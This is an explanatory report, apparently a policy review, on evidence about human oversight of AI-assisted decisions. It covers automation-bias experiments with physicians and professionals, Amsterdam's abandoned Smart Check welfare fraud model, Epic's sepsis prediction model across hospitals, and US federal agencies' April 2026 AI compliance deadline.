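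Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so physicians may have lost about 28 points on each of those, assuming the errors didn't affect their work on the other three. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted it.

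So 20 hours of training does not make physicians immune to automation bias. But the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. Finding out would require four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with and without errors.

An earlier trial by a similar method shows the opposite danger. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians diagnosed similar written cases, and those with access to a language model scored 27.5 points higher than those without. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they must have rejected or overlooked a good deal of sound advice. The researchers conclude that physicians need AI education. That may be true, but this trial had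 no untrained group either, so it measured only the benefit of access to the model.

### Does professional experience help?

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated, so these figures don't carry over directly to hospitals.

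Later experiments in other fields found the same pattern, with smaller differences. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online judged tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online recruits 76%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. On easy trials where the advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for the public. A participant's background in AI made no detectable difference.

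Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their military training, so the 10-point gap does not measure the training's effect. Still, these results suggest that knowing the task protects people at least as much as knowing about AI. Someone who has assessed thousands of benefit claims can recognise an odd recommendation without understanding how the software produced it. An employer that replaces experienced caseworkers with cheaper staff who have taken an AI course may therefore lose more than it gains.

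### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

EU law relies on competent people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how well professionals without special training do this. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in two countries for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

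The researchers had 528 members of the public act as applicants for "jobs" and "loans". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict these real outcomes. The "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

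Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and the researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. One group decided alone, a second had advice from the fair model, and a third had advice from the generic one. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

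The warning had no detectable effect, as participants were equally likely to follow either model. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those advised by the generic model, which preferred men and Germans, discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices equally with or without AI advice.

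Yet these professionals often overrode the model. Even when its recommendation was clear, with a two-point difference in overall grade between applicants, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The distinction hardly matters to applicants, because the overrides did not remove the model's discrimination.

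In interviews with 13 participants, professionals saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had been right, neither of which a course on how AI works would provide. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

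The experiment has limits. Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a job, and the participants never met the applicants or had to justify a choice to a manager. No group had training in discrimination or AI. The experiment shows the effect of a brief warning to experienced professionals, and most proposed training would involve more than a warning.

### Civil servants and selective acceptance

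Reviewers may also accept advice when it confirms what they already believe. Gaudeul and colleagues relate their work to other research on this problem, including two 2023 Dutch studies of public officials.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in which people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not trust the algorithm more than the expert in any of them. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants and took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair. The researchers suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, it had an effect that training courses aim for, but nobody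 knows how long the effect lasted.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations did not increase their trust. This tendency helps when the officer is right and the software is wrong, but it is a problem if an agency bought the software to correct officers' mistakes.

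The newer experiments support Green's conclusion that human oversight often fails, but they suggest more than one reason. Some reviewers defer to the software too much, some too little, and some according to their own prejudices. Training against automation bias would not help an agency whose staff already ignore the software whenever they dislike its answer.

### Changing what reviewers see, and when

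A deployer can change how reviewers work instead of trying to change the reviewers. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, divides the remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer can make them weigh the evidence. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs on 199 people. People using these designs accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw the AI's answer with a simple explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so staff might look for ways to avoid them. Slowing people down may also just make them more suspicious of the AI. In the Estonian experiment, pupils who took longer over a decision tended to accept fewer wrong answers but also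 fewer correct ones.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's output suits a fraud flag or a credit score, because a caseworker can write down "pay" or "refuse" and then compare. It makes less sense when an AI agent drafts a letter, because a caseworker who wrote the letter first would not need the agent. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most remedies for over-reliance come from research on choices with right and wrong answers, and that much less is known about writing. It also reviews earlier work and finds that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance.

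Giving people more information can make them trust AI advice more, whether it is right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice that was correct 75% of the time. Under one design, participants followed 68% of the correct advice and overrode 44% of the wrong advice. Under another, they followed 77% and overrode 35%. The richer interfaces changed how often participants followed the AI but not how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice.

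People made the right choice about 67% of the time under the second design and 62% under the first, because three-quarters of the advice was correct and they followed it more often under the second. In the worked example, only 15% of flags are right. If caseworkers followed correct and incorrect flags at the same rates as people in the experiment, they would judge 42% of flags correctly under the second design and 47% under the first. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that a new screen improves decisions, even though it could make a benefit office's decisions worse.

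Citations had a similar effect on 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Help from a language model raised their overall accuracy from 71% to 83%. When a physician's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician switched 34% of the time if the model gave no supporting citation and 77% if it did. But when the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept it 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. These figures compare different answers rather than randomly assigned groups, so differences between the cases may explain part of the effect. The finding also conflicts with earlier research, cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), in which sources helped people both accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones.

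Three quite different measures thus had much the same result:

| Measure | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Text about ChatGPT's workings and limits (Puppart and Aru) | 81% → 63% | 44% → 51% (not significant) |
| Different presentation of the advice (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | 68% → 77% | 44% → 35% |
| Supporting citation (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) | 34% → 77% | 92% → 35% |

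A measure that improved people's judgement would raise both figures. These all raised one and lowered the other.

Showing uncertainty looks more promising, because it can point to the answers that need checking. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the wording. The best recent test is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the 2025 trial, three of the six cases came with deliberately flawed advice. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice.

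The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The rating for each case was the average from three other language models, which may be better at spotting errors that researchers planted than natural errors that all the models share. An agency that copied the idea would first need to check whether its warning light turns red for the mistakes its own system makes.

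### Making someone answer for the result

Rules often assume that people check more carefully if they are responsible for the outcome. Few experiments test this directly, but *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a company describes its AI changes who feels responsible. In the experiment, 813 managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. All the managers saw the same documents, but some read that an AI tool had produced them, some that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

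The "AI employee" label made no significant difference on average, but it did affect managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts (23% of the 1,261 managers in the initial survey worked for one). It lowered these managers' score on a combined measure of how many errors they caught and how many of their flags were right, from 0.44 to about 0.37. With the label, they also assigned about 9 percentage points less responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system, and they asked for another review more often, even though unnecessary requests carried a penalty.

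Rogelberg (2026) reported these findings for Fortune in *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. The headline fits the subgroup but not the whole sample. Organisations with AI agents on their charts also tended to be larger and keener on AI. The researchers found no sign that size, sector or AI use explained the result, but it is a preliminary subgroup finding and needs to be replicated. The experiment varied only a label and did not test what happens when a manager expects to explain a mistake to an auditor or a court.

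In the same study, 98% of managers in the comparison group asked for another review when there was no penalty for asking, but only 45% did when an unnecessary request carried a penalty. If an agency lets caseworkers refer any doubtful case to a specialist without penalty, they may refer all of their cases.

Paying people to be accurate is a weak substitute for holding them accountable. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that the researchers chose because it was usually wrong on their questions. Paying participants to be accurate raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, but people without the AI reached 27%. The paid participants seem to have tried a little harder without knowing which answers to doubt.

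### Impact assessment forms in a classroom

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, studied whether impact assessment forms make people think about what could go wrong. They asked 38 university students with some knowledge of machine learning to play scientist, product manager and user representative in small teams. Each team had one 80-minute class to complete a form from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US federal Chief Information Officers Council. The imagined product was a realistic video chatbot, either for general use or for screening job candidates.

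Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. After the exercise, they also suggested more ways to reduce harm, and some raised effects on people who would never use the product, such as job losses. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale.

The harms students noticed depended on the form they used. Five students who completed Microsoft's form listed stereotyping as a top concern, and nobody else did. The US form was the only one that asked about children, and several students who used it worried about them. So a form can remind people of a harm they had overlooked, but it may help little with harms that its writers overlooked too. If a form has no question about base rates, a team without technical expertise may never think of them.

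Johnson and Heidari call their evidence preliminary and ran no significance tests. Every team used a form, so an 80-minute discussion without one might have worked as well. Because the products were imaginary, nobody could check whether the students had found real defects or whether a company would have fixed them.

### Faster work in two Brazilian offices

Government training programmes often aim instead to teach staff how to use AI. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes a 20-hour course for public servants in Brazil's Federal District. The course covered how generative AI works, how to write prompts, which platforms to use, the risks, and the legal limits on confidential data. Two internal control offices, in the health and economic development departments, adopted the method along with free versions of commercial chatbots.

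At the health department's office, the average time to process a case fell by 18%, from about 18 days in 2023 to about 15 in 2024. At the economic development office, it fell by half in 2025, and staff produced 85% more technical reports. These are useful gains if the work was as good as before, but the study did not measure whether staff noticed when a chatbot was wrong. The health office reported no problems with AI during the period, which could mean that staff made no serious mistakes or that nobody found them. The economic development office required staff to review every AI-assisted draft, but Gomes does not report how many errors they caught.

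The figures can't show that training caused even the gains in speed. Neither office had an untrained comparison group, and staff received the course and the new way of working at the same time. The 2023 baseline also included an emergency, when the health office had to rush through a batch of cases about to expire. Gomes discloses that he developed the method, taught the course, managed both offices and signed the health office's report. An independent study that planted errors in a sample of drafts would be far more informative about safety.

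### From a short test to months of casework

Many of these experiments lasted less than two hours and used invented cases, which may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. The studies that did find it under such conditions had much weaker evidence.

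In a large trial in real casework, reported in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether child-protection workers could see an algorithm's predictions when deciding which reports to investigate. In a sample of 4,681, access to the predictions reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. Workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the algorithm, and investigated Black children less. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. The trial did not test training and covered only one algorithm at one agency, but it is strong evidence that human review can work.

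Practice with AI can improve or weaken people's own skills. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), software checked clinicians' work during real patient visits and gave red alerts for possible mistakes. The share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who did not. The clinicians had apparently learned from the alerts to avoid common mistakes. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes a four-week MIT Media Lab study in which people judged whether headlines and images were genuine. Participants did better with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had dropped by 15%. The study had only 67 participants. The results may differ because the clinicians did the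 work before receiving feedback, while a chatbot can supply the answer before the user has thought about it.

Laboratory tests could also overstate how well reviewers catch errors at work. Researchers typically plant errors in a quarter to a half of the cases, so participants soon learn to expect them. A caseworker who checks drafts from a good AI agent might encounter one serious error a week, when tired and short of time. None of these experiments shows how well training helps reviewers catch such an error months later.

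On present evidence, training reliably increases what staff know about AI, and practical training can probably get them to ask more follow-up questions, at least for a few days. Training does not reliably help them catch wrong advice without also making them reject more correct advice. Teaching staff about one system's known weaknesses, with practice on real examples and feedback on the results, seems more promising than a general course, but no trial discussed here has compared the two among caseworkers.

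A deployer could run that comparison itself. It could add closed cases with known errors to the queue, train half the caseworkers first, and count both kinds of mistake in each group for several months. This would take some staff time, and the deployer would need to make sure that no test case led to a real payment or penalty. DWP already does something similar when it mixes control cases with the claims its fraud model flags.

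## Measurements of systems in use

In 2023 Amsterdam tested a fraud detection model on welfare applicants. The city measured how often the model was wrong and for which applicants, then abandoned it. It also gave journalists the code and test results, so outsiders know far more about this failure than about most systems still in use.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart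 Check to take over the first screening. It hoped for fewer investigations, with more of them justified, and projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year.

The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how much each factor adds to a score. Smart Check used 15 factors, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the team tried to avoid proxies for these traits, such as postcodes.

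Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, warned that such data carries over old biases. The city also admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

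The team then had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

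The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and all other applicants by the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That choice had a drawback. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought the third measure down to 13.7% for both groups, the model would still have flagged 26% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate (13.7 / 53) and 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate (13.7 / 40.3).

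### Advice, objections and bias tests

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The city first presented the plan to it in late 2021.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the experiment. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of year of birth and to the lack of democratic control, according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam. The team removed age and several other variables and continued the experiment.

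The first bias test followed in May 2022. The team ran the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

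The team ran the same test on the caseworkers, which deployers rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without that comparison, the city would have judged the model as if the caseworkers were unbiased.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, the team gave less weight to those of people with non-Western nationalities and more to those of people with Western nationalities. It did the reverse for cases that did not deserve investigation. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

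Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for nearly two years, objected that fixing one characteristic would not protect people who belonged to several groups, such as migrant women. Lighthouse Reports later found that reweighting had widened the gap between parents and other applicants. The city had never checked whether applicants had children.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

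Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications during its live pilot in the spring and summer of 2023. In the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the city promised that one employee would check each flag before an investigation began, a second would investigate, and a third would decide. Staff also received training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

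Lighthouse Reports and the city disagree about the results. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, so the bias had reversed. The city says that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

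Part of the disagreement may come from the pilot's design. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. An experienced evaluator would probably have suggested keeping the old method for a random share of applications.

The pilot was also small for a bias test. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the women and 8.2% of the men, the rate for women would be 22% higher. But that would be about 80 women and 66 men, and chance alone could easily produce such a gap. The city's word "inconclusive" may therefore be fair on bias, but any claim that the model was unbiased would be inconclusive too.

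The increase in investigations has a likelier explanation. More than half the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that this threshold was too low. A rough calculation shows how much the base rate matters. If half the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of real applications do, and nothing else differs, then:

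real odds = odds implied by the score × (0.07 / 0.93)

A score of 0.56 implies odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. The real odds are then about 0.096, a probability of 9%. An application would need a score of about 0.94 to have a real 56% chance of deserving investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the new bias.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In early November, de Zwart formally recommended ending the pilot, because the city had not shown that the algorithm was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it. The city council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

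### Did expertise work in Amsterdam?

The technical team found the first model's bias before the model affected anyone, measured the live system, and admitted that it could not rule out discrimination. Groot Wassink, who had the power to stop the project, then did so. He told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm, so the prospect of answering to the council seems to have mattered as much as the measurements. Robodebt's managers also had a pilot, but did not evaluate it properly.

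But the specialists missed some problems or failed to get them fixed. The mismatch between the training data and real applications was visible before launch. The Participation Council, which represented claimants, had pointed to the low rate of fraud two months before the first bias test. It raised the right question about base rates without building a model, but could not make the city answer it.

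Neither the team nor any bias test could settle whether the city should profile applicants at all. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development, and complained that the council was "being informed" rather than asked. By then the technical work had narrowed the discussion to whether the model was fair enough. De Zwart told the journalists that the city had applied every responsible-AI tool to something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". De Koning still thought it could work.

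Stopping did not make the process fair either, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. It also abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because, according to the published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The city promised a new arrangement.

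### Why a hospital has to test a model on its own patients

Hospitals provide better evidence of what happens when many institutions use the same software. The best-studied case is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. An early warning could save lives, because each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

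In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients, yet the study's first author, Andrew Wong, told MedCity News (2021) that it had "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

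Epic had reported much better results, and its analysis was not wrong under its own definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the Michigan team objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A score that rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics may look accurate in a test, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

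Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare them, the researchers set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed for an alert | Share of alerts that were right |
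|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, but its results varied widely between sites. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. A buyer who compared only the AUROC figures would miss this difference.

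The results also depend on how the hospital uses the alerts. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. If they only wanted to put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, they would have to evaluate four to eight. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available and the model could produce a reliable score. Wong and colleagues had to leave these patients out of the test.

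Someone with technical safety expertise would also ask how the researchers decided who had sepsis. They relied partly on whether clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompted those orders, the patient could be counted as having sepsis partly because of the alert, which would make the alert look correct. The measured rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version went live, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

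It also cannot show how much local tuning helped, because all four systems tuned the model before switching it on. The evidence for local validation is stronger. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several Epic models performed worse, and far less consistently, in outside studies than in the company's own reports.

### Which hospitals test

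Most US hospitals report some testing. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey for the federal health department. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records. The hospitals that used it gave these answers about testing:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
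| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch | Not asked | 79% |

The share of hospitals that tested most or all of their predictive models rose more than the headline rates did. This distinction also seems to explain some lower figures reported elsewhere. MedTech Dive reported a Health Affairs study, based on the same 2023 survey, in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives that study's figure for bias as 44%. Both figures are close to the share of hospitals that tested most or all of their models.

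Hardly any hospitals said they did no testing. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring, and these were nearly all the hospitals that did not report a test. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person does not know whether anyone has checked a model, it seems unlikely that anyone has checked it effectively, although a clinical department might have.

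The survey also asked who was accountable for evaluation. Two-thirds of hospitals named a special committee or task force, 60% named the heads of divisions or departments, and only 41% named IT staff. Most hospitals (74%) named more than one group, so, as with the three lines of defence, each group may rely on the others to do the evaluation.

Local testing depends partly on a hospital's resources. Chang and colleagues found that medium and large hospitals, urban hospitals and members of hospital systems were more likely to test for accuracy and bias locally. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports lower testing rates at rural hospitals, critical access hospitals (which are small and remote) and hospitals serving deprived areas. Some of these hospitals have nothing to test because they don't use predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in a system.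 Hospitals with few resources that do buy a model may have nobody to discover that it needs a different threshold.

The 2024 figures on testing cover only predictive models, and hospitals' use of generative AI has since grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common application, used at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. A hospital can check a predictive model's sepsis score against what happened to the patient, but to check a note, someone has to compare it with what was said in the consultation.

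### When staff overrule a score

The rate at which staff reject an AI system's advice is hard to interpret without knowing how often the advice is wrong. In the worked example, caseworkers who made no mistakes would reject 85% of the flags, but the same rate would be alarming for a system that was nearly always right. Amsterdam's register entry does not include the number of flags that staff rejected.

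Better evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline have used a risk score since 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. The staff also hear the allegation and can look at the family's records. For some of the highest scores, they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what happened when a technical fault caused a child welfare screening tool to show some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is more encouraging than most laboratory results on automation bias, and it comes from experienced staff making decisions about real families.

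In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the same county had followed the algorithm alone, there would have been a 20% disparity between its investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. With workers making the decisions, the disparity was 9%. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm's score left out. The smaller disparity does not prove that each decision was better, since that depends on which children were in danger.

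These workers benefited mainly from having information about the case and the freedom to act on it. But overriding a wrong score corrects only one decision, and the fault that produced it continues to affect the next family. To find the fault, someone has to collect the overrides, look for a pattern and recalculate the scores from the original data. Caseworkers and technical staff therefore catch different errors, and an agency that records overrides without analysing them gets only part of the benefit.

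### Who agrees to be measured

Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents as soon as the newsroom asked, while similar requests in other countries and cities had taken more than a year. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French family benefits agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. A city that expects to look good is more likely to share its files, so the average welfare model may well be worse than Amsterdam's Smart Check.

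Privacy law limited even Amsterdam's openness. The city could not share individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists saw no sign of manipulation, but they had to trust the city's figures.

The hospital evidence has a similar bias. The sepsis researchers worked largely at university medical centres with the staff to run such a study. Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and hospitals without staff to test a model may also have lacked the staff to respond.

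None of these studies compares similar institutions with and without expert review. Such a comparison would be difficult even with complete data. Hospitals that test their models are also larger and more often part of a hospital system, so if they miss fewer cases, the reason could be better staffing rather than better testing. Nobody knows what a city with Amsterdam's model but no data scientists would have done, although Rotterdam used its own welfare model on residents for years before outside scrutiny led it to stop.

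## What audits and public inventories show

Amsterdam and the university hospitals chose to share their results. Audits and disclosure rules also cover institutions that would have preferred to keep theirs private, though usually in less depth.

### The April 2026 deadline

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply seven minimum practices to every high-impact use of AI or stop that use. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and read their published AI inventories for the article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Both the answers and the inventories are self-reported.

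The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include software that helps clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, where the practices do not yet apply. Other agencies had far fewer uses to deal with, and several had not finished:

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position in April 2026 |
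|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | All nine fields completed |
| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance |
| NASA | 1 | Monitoring plan and independent review unfinished |
| State | 2 | Some practices completed; no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 1 deployed | Some practices unfinished; another system reclassified as not high-impact |
| Energy | None still deployed | Two deployed uses reclassified as not high-impact |
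| General Services Administration | Not stated | Inventory gives no risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None identified | Practices do not apply |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No update | No reply to FedScoop and no updated inventory |

Some of the agencies that did not reply use AI in the most sensitive ways. Department of Homeland Security agents, for example, have an app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies a person from a photograph by searching a biometric database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024. Some agencies may have finished the missing steps since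 April.

The deadline seems to have made some agencies stop some uses of AI. Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply, NASA said it had removed such uses, and the State Department retired a pilot. None said whether a reviewer had found a problem with the software or the project team had decided the paperwork was not worth the effort.

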